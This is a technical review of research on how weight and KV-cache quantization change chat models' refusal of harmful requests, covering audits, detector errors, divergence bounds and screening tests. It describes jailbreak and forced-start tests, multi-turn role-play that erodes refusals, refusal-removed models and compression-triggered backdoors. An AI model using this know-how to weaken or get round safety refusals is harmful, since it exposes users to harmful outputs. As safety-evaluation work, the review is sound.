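To measure refusal, an evaluator sends a model a fixed set of harmful requests and calculates the share it refuses. One common set is AdvBench, which contains 520 short, direct requests. A keyword detector can identify refusals quickly by searching the replies for phrases such as "I can't help". A judge model, a second language model that reads each request and reply, is slower but more accurate when the wording is unusual.

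Refusal rates can hide individual changes just as accuracy does. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, therefore count refusal flips, the harmful requests that the original refuses and the compressed version answers:

$$\text{refusal flip rate} = \frac{\text{requests the original refuses and the compressed version answers}}{\text{requests the original refuses}}$$

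Suppose the original model refuses 400 of 500 requests and the compressed version answers 40 of those 400, a refusal flip rate of 10%. If the compressed version also refuses 40 of the 100 requests that the original answered, both models refuse 80% overall. The flip rate doesn't count those new refusals, so it can't show by itself that a model has become more compliant on balance.

A faulty detector can also create an effect that isn't there. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026), two people labelled 100 replies from small models. On the harmful requests, a simple keyword detector found only a third of the replies that people had labelled as refusals. The sample deliberately included known failures, such as refusals with a curly apostrophe that the keyword list lacked. Outside those cases, the detector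 still found only 60%. WildGuard, a judge model built for this task, found 95%.

If a detector misses the same share of refusals in both models, the measured change is too small but has the right sign. The danger is that compression changes how a model words its refusals. Let π be the true refusal rate and s the share of refusals that the detector recognises, and assume there are no false alarms. Then

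$$\text{measured change} = s_{\text{orig}}\,(\pi_{\text{comp}}-\pi_{\text{orig}}) + (s_{\text{comp}}-s_{\text{orig}})\,\pi_{\text{comp}}$$

If both models refuse 80% of requests, but the detector recognises 90% of the original's refusals and 70% of the compressed version's, the measured refusal rate falls from 72% to 56% even though the model's safety hasn't changed.

### Early studies

Two papers from 2024 are the usual starting points. *Decoding Compressed Trust*, by Hong and colleagues, tested compressed models on eight aspects of trustworthiness. Abbas and colleagues summarize its result as showing that moderate quantization is largely harmless. *Silent Alarm* (2026), a paper on how models represent danger internally, adds that compression could either weaken or strengthen refusal. The other 2024 paper, *Beyond Perplexity*, by Xu and colleagues, tested pruned and quantized models for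 toxic and biased text and for unequal treatment of dialects. According to Ferrara's *QuantiBias* (2026), it showed that the safety of generated text can get worse even when task accuracy doesn't.

### Good text quality, fewer refusals

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether developers can skip safety tests when a model's text quality survives quantization. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each model was tested in several GGUF formats, and most were also tested in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. The quality scores include BERTScore, which measures how closely a reply matches a reference text in meaning, ROUGE-L, which does the same for wording, and a measure of coherence.

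Kadadekar classed a build as a "hidden danger" if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points while refusals fell by at least 10. Nine builds met this definition:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
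| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine are among the study's 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. Two more of those 11, both from Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality as well as refusing less often, so a quality check would have caught them. By contrast, when a judge model counted the refusals, no Q4_K_M build's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points.

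These figures don't isolate the effect of format, because Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in other software. The baselines appear to be GGUF files too. Llama-3.2-1B's text quality score rose by more than 8 points under both AWQ and GPTQ, which rounding alone is unlikely to cause. A difference in how the programs format prompts could have both raised the quality score and lowered refusals. As described earlier, changing only the software used to run one uncompressed model changed its jailbreak success rate by 8.9 points. The largest falls in refusals here are six or seven times that, but the smaller ones are of similar size.

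The results also depend on how refusals are counted. The falls in the table seem to come from pattern matching, and for one Mistral-7B build, pattern matching and the judge differed by 65 points. By the judge's count, no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points, so the one in the table would fall below the 10-point threshold, but the largest changes under AWQ and GPTQ were still 57 and 51 points. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 90% of 11,470 labels, and Kadadekar reports that using its labels changed none of the classifications.

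The study's only author chose the thresholds and tested no model above 7 billion parameters. Similarity to a reference text is also a weaker check than a good set of benchmarks. The results are strong evidence that such scores can't replace a refusal test, but much weaker evidence that AWQ and GPTQ are generally less safe than GGUF. Von Rad and colleagues used stronger capability tests and 30 datasets on safety, fairness, privacy and related qualities, and similarly found that compressed models can keep their performance without keeping these qualities.

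### Compressing only the cache

Xu and colleagues quantized only the key-value cache and left the weights at 16 bits. They tested 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. Of these prompts, 541 tested instruction following, and some of the others were harmless requests. They used WildGuard to classify the replies. The table shows five of the models at or near the point where refusals began to fail on AdvBench.

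| Model | Cache precision | Refusal flips (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 bits | 90.3 | Already 1,803 times the original's at 6 bits |
| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | 15.2 | 1.03 times the original's |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 bits | 51.6 | Clearly higher |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 bits | 58.1 | Already up to 31.0 at 3 bits |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | 91.8 | Collapsed at the same point |

Mistral-7B is the clearest case of a model losing refusals without a large change in perplexity. Compression raised its perplexity by 3%, which is about the rise that Q4_K_M caused in Llama-3.1-8B and one that engineers routinely accept. But the compressed model answered more than one in seven of the harmful requests that the original had refused.

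In the other four models, a rise in perplexity would have alerted testers to the loss of refusals, although Xu and colleagues describe that loss as invisible to standard metrics. Qwen2.5-7B's score for following instructions also fell from 69.5% to 16.8% at 6 bits, so an ordinary benchmark would have revealed the damage. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose too early to show when refusals were lost, as it had already increased sharply at 3 bits, when only 1.7% of refusals had flipped.

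No single precision was safe for every model. Refusals began to collapse at 6 bits in Qwen2.5-7B, while Gemma-2-9B lost only 0.8% of them at 3 bits. The same bit count can also affect refusals differently depending on the software and number format. In the vLLM engine, two 8-bit floating-point cache formats flipped 30.3% and 7.1% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, while simulated 8-bit rounding to evenly spaced values flipped 0.2%.

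A badly damaged model may refuse more requests and still be less safe. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B largely lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It refused 85.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.0%, but answered 54.9% of the harmful requests it had refused before.

### Audits with smaller losses, or none

Abbas and colleagues tested eight chat models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. After they corrected the automated counts using human labels, 4-bit quantization with NF4 lowered the average refusal rate from 63.6% to 60.0% and raised the rate of harmful replies by 2.6 points. An improved keyword detector alone would have put the fall in refusals at 4.7 points instead of 3.6. For the correction, they assumed that the automated labels err in the same way before and after quantization, but they had too few human-labelled replies to confirm this.

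The average hides large differences between models. SmolLM2-1.7B refused harmful requests 18.5 points less often at 4 bits, as measured by the improved detector, while four of the eight models changed by 1.2 points or less. At 8 bits, SmolLM2-1.7B refused about 10 points more often than the original. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 22.4 points at 4 bits in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

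Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, found that the best quantization method depends on the model. They collected 1,067 sensitive questions and used a judge that matched human ratings 92% of the time to decide which replies were safe.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B: safe replies (%) | Mistral-7B: safe replies (%) |
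|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| 4-bit QUIK | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| 4-bit QuIP# | 84.4 | 79.5 |

QUIK left Llama as safe as before but did the most damage to Mistral's safety. A later version of the study audited 66 quantized variants and again found that no method was consistently safest.

The same study shows that a multiple-choice safety test is a poor substitute for measuring refusals, because a model can choose the safe answer on the test and still comply with a harmful request. Kharinaev and colleagues included a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusals deliberately removed. Only 63.3% of its replies were safe. Yet on SafetyBench, which asks multiple-choice questions about safe behaviour, it scored 73.9%, the same as the original model.

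Other work found even less change. According to Abbas and colleagues, Prasad and Pal (2026) found that standard 4-bit quantization had little effect on the safety of most models, and that sampling temperature had a larger effect. Ferrara tested Qwen3.6-27B in versions from 16 down to 1.13 bits per weight, and every quantized version refused about 98% of directly harmful requests. This model is larger than most of those above, which may have helped.

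Ferrara found a different problem in open-ended answers. When prompts in eight languages left room for a stereotype, an independent judge found one in about a quarter of the quantized models' replies. The same models chose the unbiased option in about 97% of ambiguous multiple-choice questions, so a developer who relied on refusals and multiple-choice tests would have missed the bias.

It's less clear that compression caused this. The rate was nearly flat according to the independent judge, at 23.8% at 4 bits, 26.7% at 2 bits and 26.6% at 1 bit. It rose steadily from 4.2% to 7.8% according to a smaller judge from the same model family, but that judge missed most of what the independent judge found, so Ferrara treats the increase as provisional. Individual answers did change in work by Rath and Maliakkal (2026), which Ferrara cites, where 3-bit quantization turned 6–21% of previously unbiased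 multiple-choice answers into stereotyped ones.

### Why do the audits disagree?

Findings disagree partly because some compression methods also retrain the model. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported that quantized versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with far more harmful requests than the original, while their conversation scores stayed close to the original's. The original complied with 0.3% of AdvBench requests. Three methods that retrain the model during quantization raised this to 18.5%, 16.9% and 42.3% at 4 bits, even with harmless sample data.

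At 8 bits, the rates were almost as high, at 17.1%, 15.1% and 41.7%. The retraining is a more likely main cause than rounding, because rounding to 8 bits should do far less damage than rounding to 4, and even light fine-tuning can weaken refusals. These results therefore provide little evidence about methods that only round the weights.

Differences remain when the weights are only rounded. Kaya (2026) investigated why in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, using three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Kaya specified the main tests before collecting the data, but in a private record rather than a public registry. Each quantized version answered the same prompts as its original, and Kaya compared their answers using McNemar's test for paired data. An 8-bit version served as a control.

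The control was needed because the labels on individual prompts were unstable. In one setting, 8-bit quantization changed the judge's label for 3–10% of prompts, but the overall rate of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. Counting only refusal flips would have made the 8-bit versions look less safe than they were.

At 4 bits, two of the three models changed how often they complied with harmful requests, in opposite directions. On 562 harmful requests, in a set-up that made refusing harder, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. But Llama's refusals of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not simply become safer. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either setting.

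Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. For each model that had shifted, Kaya built six versions with random errors of the same overall size in place of the real rounding errors. Three contained the real errors in shuffled order, and three contained Gaussian noise. In other versions, Kaya scaled the real errors up or down, or reversed their signs. The table shows the percentage-point change in harmful replies.

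| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Random errors of the same size, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Random errors of the same size, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |
| Half the 4-bit error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the 4-bit error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| 4-bit error with signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| 4-bit AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
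| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The random errors had an average effect close to zero, whereas the effect of the real error depended on its size and sign. The shift therefore depends on which weights rounding raises and which it lowers, and that pattern varies by quantizer. This would explain why two audits can disagree even about the same model. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B fell 22.7 points, while that of Kaya's build did not change significantly. The two studies also used different prompts and software, so differences between the AWQ files may not be the only reason.

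The evidence is weaker for Llama than for Qwen. Llama's three shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points, nearly half of the real shift, while its three Gaussian versions averaged +2.5. Averaging all six gives a figure near zero, which hides this difference, and six random versions are too few to tell whether Llama also tends to refuse more under disturbances that resemble rounding. With the signs reversed, neither model differed significantly from its original, but both differed clearly from the 4-bit version.

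The size of the shift is uncertain too. Kaya was the only person to label replies, and by those labels Qwen's increase was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. The judge's figure was lower, probably because many replies were cut off at the 128-token limit just as they were starting to comply. All three models are small, so the directions of these shifts may not be typical of 4-bit models. The results also don't cover models deliberately prepared to misbehave once quantized, which other researchers have shown to be possible.

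### Why refusal can change when perplexity doesn't

Perplexity can miss changes in refusal because it is usually measured on Wikipedia text, which hardly ever contains a harmful request and a reply to it. Even if the text included such exchanges, averaging over all the tokens would hide most of the change, because refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, according to earlier research that Kaya cites.

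Xu and colleagues offer a further explanation, based on the model's internal activations. At each layer, the activations for a token form a list of thousands of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal depends largely on the position along a single direction in that space. Perplexity depends on all the dimensions together. Let α be the signal strength (energy) per dimension along the refusal directions, divided by the average over all dimensions. If rounding error is spread evenly, then

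$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio}_{\text{refusal}} = \alpha \times \text{signal-to-noise ratio}_{\text{overall}}$$

Suppose the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the rounding error overall. If α is 0.01, the signal is only 10 times as strong as the error along the refusal directions, so an error that hardly affects most predictions could still disturb refusals. The argument works only if the refusal directions carry unusually little of the signal, which Xu and colleagues state as a condition. The values of α they suggest are the ones that would fit their results.

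Shared scales can make the problem worse. When channels (the individual numbers in the cached lists) share a scale, the one with the widest range sets the step size for all of them. If a channel important for refusal has a tenth of that range, giving it its own scale would make its step size ten times smaller and cut its error variance by 99%. Separate scales would hardly help if refusal depends on the widest channels instead.

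Finer scales helped some models much more than others. With one scale for every 64 channels, Gemma-2-9B's refusal flips at 2 bits fell from 91.8% to 2.7%, but Qwen2.5-7B's at 4 bits fell only from 90.3% to 88.2%. Keeping Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits cut its flips to 1.9%. These repairs show where the damaging errors arose, but not that the errors affected refusal in particular. Perplexity had risen sharply in both models, so the repairs probably restored much else too. In Mistral-7B, where perplexity had stayed low, finer scales only halved the flips, from 15.2% to 7.3%.

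Direct measurements of the refusal direction give mixed support. Kadadekar found that every AWQ and GPTQ build had nearly the same direction as the original (cosine similarity above 0.97), even builds that had lost most of their refusals. Kaya measured how far quantization moved the activations along the direction. In both models whose behaviour changed, the activations moved the way that change would suggest. But they moved about as far in some versions whose behaviour had not changed, and across all of Qwen's versions the link between movement and behaviour was not statistically significant.

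## What could a small divergence guarantee about safety behaviour?

If two models give nearly the same probability to every possible reply to a set of prompts, they must refuse those prompts about equally often. This is the only firm guarantee that a small divergence provides. But 4-bit models typically diverge far too much for the guarantee to be useful, and most published divergence figures come from text that contains no refusals.

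### From whole replies to refusals

Suppose a model samples its reply to a harmful request at random. Let P be the original's probability distribution over complete replies, Q the compressed version's, and A the set of all replies that count as refusals. Then

$$|P(A)-Q(A)| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Total variation measures how much probability compression moves between replies. The probability of a refusal can't fall by more than that total, because it falls only if probability moves from refusals to other replies. The same limit applies to any other behaviour that someone could recognise from the reply, such as giving dangerous medical advice.

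Pinsker's inequality, given earlier for single tokens, also holds for whole replies:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)/2}$$

For a set of prompts, both limits hold for the averages over those prompts.

The whole-reply KL is the sum of the KL divergences at each token, averaged over replies that the original model samples for these prompts. A divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.2 nats over 200 tokens. The square root of half of that is 0.316, so the refusal rate could change by up to 31.6 percentage points.

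| KL per token (nats) | KL over 200 tokens | Largest possible change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 1 point |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 10 points |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 31.6 points |
| 0.01 | 2 | 100 points |

Pinsker's inequality limits how much the probability of any behaviour, such as refusal, can change. Once the divergence over a response totals 2 nats, that limit reaches 100 percentage points and rules nothing out. This takes 200 tokens at 0.01 nats per token, but only 19 at 0.108, the median Felicio found for simulated 4-bit rounding. Another limit on total variation distance (TV), TV ≤ √(1 − e^−KL), never quite reaches 100 points, but it still allows a change of 93 points at 2 nats.

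To guarantee that safety behaviour changes by at most 1 point, the divergence would have to be as small as a millionth of a nat per token, which evaluators can hardly measure. In llama.cpp's test of Llama 3 8B, the saved file introduced an error about 550 times that size. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* compared running the same model with and without cached results, and found that PyTorch's standard routine misstated the small divergence between the two by more than 600% in both FP32 and FP16.

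The limit is somewhat tighter when we know how often the original model refuses. Sorting replies into refusals and everything else can't increase KL divergence, so if the original refuses 98% of requests and the whole-reply KL is 0.2 nats, the compressed version must still refuse at least about 76%.

All these figures are upper bounds on the change in refusal rate. A model reaches the bound only if all the probability that moves goes from refusals to compliant replies, or all of it goes the other way. Most of it probably moves between replies that differ only in wording. For example, a shift from "I can't help with that" to "I cannot help with that" adds to total variation without changing the refusal rate.

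The limits also don't cover greedy decoding. Suppose a model has a 0.51 probability of starting its reply with "I", which leads to a refusal, and a 0.49 probability of starting with "Sure", which leads to an answer. If compression swaps these probabilities, the refusal rate under sampling falls by only 2 percentage points, but the greedy reply changes from a refusal to an answer. The studies by Kaya and by Xu and colleagues both used greedy decoding, so a small whole-reply KL would not have ruled out the changes they found.

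### Measuring the distance between whole replies

An evaluator can also estimate total variation directly, as Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, explain. The original model samples a reply x, and the evaluator multiplies the token probabilities to find how likely each model was to write it. The reply's score is

$$\max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right)$$

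A reply that the compressed version is 30% less likely to write scores 0.3, and one that it is at least as likely to write scores 0. The average score over all the original's replies equals the total variation. To estimate it within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, the evaluator needs

$$N = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

replies. For an estimate within 5 points at 95% confidence, that is 738 replies. For one within 1 point, it is 18,445. The replies can come from prompts drawn at random from a test set, and the result is then the average for that set. Price and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant factor, no method can manage with fewer next-token predictions in the worst case. Without access to the models' probabilities the cost is much higher. In one simulation, an estimate based only on sampled tokens needed about 600 times as many queries for the same accuracy.

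Even a direct measurement of total variation can give a very loose ceiling on changes in behaviour. Price and colleagues compared two inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, running the same uncompressed Qwen3-0.6B weights. For 500-token stories about a robot learning to paint, the total variation was 0.586. By that figure alone, the rate of any behaviour could differ by up to 58.6 percentage points between the engines.

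About half of the distance arose because each engine sampled only from its 20 most probable tokens. Sometimes one engine's reply included a token that was not on the other's list, so the other engine could never have produced that reply. KL divergence is infinite in such cases, and Pinsker's inequality then gives no limit on total variation. When both engines sampled from their top 100 tokens, total variation fell to 0.45. For a coding prompt with the original 20-token setting, it was 0.37.

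The formula for N also gives the number of replies needed to estimate one model's refusal rate within ε. An evaluator who mainly cares about refusals therefore learns more by counting refusals in both models' replies to the prompts. Total variation, however, bounds the change in every behaviour on those prompts, including behaviours nobody thought to test.

### Why a figure from other text guarantees nothing

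The limits above hold only if divergence is measured on the original model's replies to the prompts of interest. Wikipedia text contains almost no refusals, so two models could make identical predictions for every token of it and still respond differently to every harmful request.

If an evaluator reports only the mean divergence, a large change in refusals can go unnoticed even when the test text includes some safety prompts. Suppose 1% of the scored tokens decide whether a reply is a refusal, and compression causes a divergence of 1 nat at each of them. Those tokens add only 0.01 nats to the mean, but a divergence of 1 nat is enough for the probability of refusing to fall from 95% to 29%.

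Helcig and colleagues disturbed models by increasing amounts and saw no loss of benchmark accuracy until the mean KL divergence reached roughly 0.01. Their benchmarks covered reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and retrieval from long texts, but not refusals.

Kaya's version of Llama-3.2-3B with half the 4-bit rounding error is a real case of this kind. It complied with jailbreaks 5.8 points less often than the original, but its average negative log-probability on the original's replies to 200 harmless prompts rose by only 0.005 nats per token. A perplexity check would probably miss a rise that small. This model became more cautious, but the change in likelihood did not indicate a shift in either direction.

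Dilution is a particular problem for refusals because a few tokens largely determine whether a model refuses. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful requests to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

They then tested how much these openings matter. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When they made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. When they made the chat models begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate rose from near zero to over 50%. The KL divergence between the chat and base models was also much higher at the first few tokens than later in the reply.

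An evaluator can therefore apply the limit to only the opening of a reply. If the KL divergence over the first five tokens totals 0.005 nats, the share of replies that open with a refusal can change by at most 5 points. This limit is much tighter than the one for a 200-token reply, but the evaluator has to measure the divergence at those five positions, where near-ties may be common.

It also covers only how replies begin. In one of Kaya's tests, many replies from the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B opened with something like a refusal and then started to comply. How much the later tokens matter also depends on the model's training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard one between the 20th and 100th tokens.

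### How many prompts does a direct test need?

Suppose the original refuses 300 independent harmful requests, and the compressed version refuses all of them too. If compression actually flips a share p of such refusals, the chance of seeing no flips is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

For p = 1%, this is about 5%. The test therefore rules out flip rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. A service that received 100,000 requests of this kind could still answer up to about 1,000 that the original model would have refused.

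With no flips in n prompts, the upper limit on the flip rate is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts. One flip in 300 prompts raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and three flips raise it to about 2.6%. Paraphrases of one request don't count as independent prompts.

The result applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaya found two shifts at 4 bits, and each appeared in only one kind of test. In the forced-start test, the model had to continue from the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. In the free-start test, it received a jailbreak prompt and generated its own opening. Qwen2.5-3B produced more harmful content after a forced start but showed no clear change after a free one. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell only after a free start.

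Conversations can also give different results from single requests. Xu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache lost refusals on AdvBench, which uses single requests, but lost none in conversations where a user gradually built trust, changed the subject or set up a role-play. Qwen2.5-7B lost 75% of its refusals in those conversations.

### Two cheap screens

Kadadekar proposes a quick check called the Refusal Template Stability Index. It compares four features of the compressed version's refusals with the original's:

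- the share that use the most common opening
- the number of different openings, relative to the number of refusals
- how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings
- their average length

The index scales each change to a value between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average. A score below 0.10 means low risk. The idea is that a model losing its refusals also loses its stock phrases. Across Kadadekar's builds, the number of different openings did rise as refusals fell.

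The index flagged all ten builds that Kadadekar considered dangerous: the nine "hidden dangers" described earlier and one borderline case. It rated 23 of the 45 compressed builds as low risk. But Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cut-off using those same builds. A further check recalculated the weights with one build left out at a time but kept the same features and cut-off. Other builds of the same model also stayed in the data, which made the check easier to pass.

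Even ignoring this problem, detecting ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. The best single feature, the number of different openings, detected nine of the ten. The change in refusal rate detected only eight, which is odd because a large fall in refusals is part of the definition of a dangerous build. The feature and the definition may count refusals differently.

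The index also saves less work than it seems to. An evaluator needs both models' replies to harmful requests to calculate it, so the only step it saves is judging which replies are refusals. Kadadekar describes it as a way to decide which builds need closer testing, not as a certificate of safety, and says it needs recalibration for other models and software.

Xu and colleagues designed their screen, per-channel reduction, for cache quantization. An evaluator first quantizes one layer's cache at a time, using at least 50 prompts, to find the layer where this flips the most refusals. The evaluator then quantizes that layer in two ways, once with a single scale for all channels and once with a separate scale for each:

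$$\text{per-channel reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{flip rate with separate scales}}{\text{flip rate with one scale}}$$

If one scale flips 30% of refusals and separate scales flip 6%, the reduction is 80%. A large reduction suggests that finer scales will protect refusals, while a small one suggests keeping the most sensitive layers at 16 bits. The procedure takes about 35 minutes on a GPU.

This screen helps choose a repair, but it doesn't show whether the repaired model is safe. Xu and colleagues report that the screen identified the right kind of repair for all nine of their main models and for OLMo-2-7B, the only model they held back for testing. In OLMo-2-7B, finer scales restored 97.2% of the lost refusals.

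The evidence for the published rule has some inconsistencies. For Yi-1.5-9B, the rule calls for both finer scales and a 16-bit cache in the most sensitive layer, but the paper prescribes only finer scales. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, the recommended finer scales increased refusal flips by 46%.

The calculation can use as few as 20 prompts, which is a small sample when flips are rare. Quantizing Gemma-2-9B's most sensitive layer flipped only 5.4% of its refusals, or about one in 20. Xu and colleagues recommend 50 prompts for models like this.

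### What an adequate comparison contains

A direct comparison has to use the exact build that people will run, in the same software and with the same prompt format. The number of bits isn't enough to identify a build. Kaya tested two versions of Qwen2.5-3B, both with 5.00 bits per weight. After a forced start, one had a harmful-reply rate 4.1 points higher than the original's, while the other, a Q4_K_M file, showed no clear change. Small differences in the prompt can also affect the comparison. Llama's chat template includes a date, so Kaya kept that date the same in all runs.

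The prompts should cover the ways people might misuse the model, such as direct requests, jailbreaks and longer conversations. The original and compressed models should answer the same prompts, and the evaluator should count changes in each direction. On Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B stopped complying with 54 but started complying with 13.

The comparison also needs a control for noise, and rerunning the original model may not be enough. When Kaya reran 100 prompts on each of two uncompressed models, every reply was identical. 8-bit versions assigned almost the same likelihood to ordinary replies as the originals did, but after a forced start they gave the same text for only 7–35% of prompts. An 8-bit version is therefore a better control. As described earlier, it changed some of the judge's verdicts without clearly shifting the overall rate.

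People need to check the judge's verdicts, including some where it gave both models' replies the same label, because it may miss the same kind of harm in both. Kaya read every pair of replies that the judge had labelled differently, plus a random sample of the other pairs, without knowing which model had written which reply. The judge labelled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, but the figure based on Kaya's labels was 38.3%. The 128-token limit probably explains much of that gap, so evaluators should let replies run long enough to show whether the model complies.

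Human checks can also show that a test is too small. Kaya had set a margin of 5 points for treating two models as equivalent. By the judge's labels, the 90% interval for the 4-bit Qwen3-4B ran from 3.6 points less harmful output to 0.4 points more, which is within the margin. By the human labels, it ran from 10.8 points less to 0.3 points more, which is too wide to establish equivalence.

Finally, the test needs harmless prompts, including some that look suspicious. These can show whether a model now refuses more requests of every kind, as Llama-3.2-3B partly did, or has become more willing to answer in general. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate on safe requests was 6.4 points lower than the original's, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Users might welcome that change on its own, but the same build also produced more harmful content after a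 forced start.
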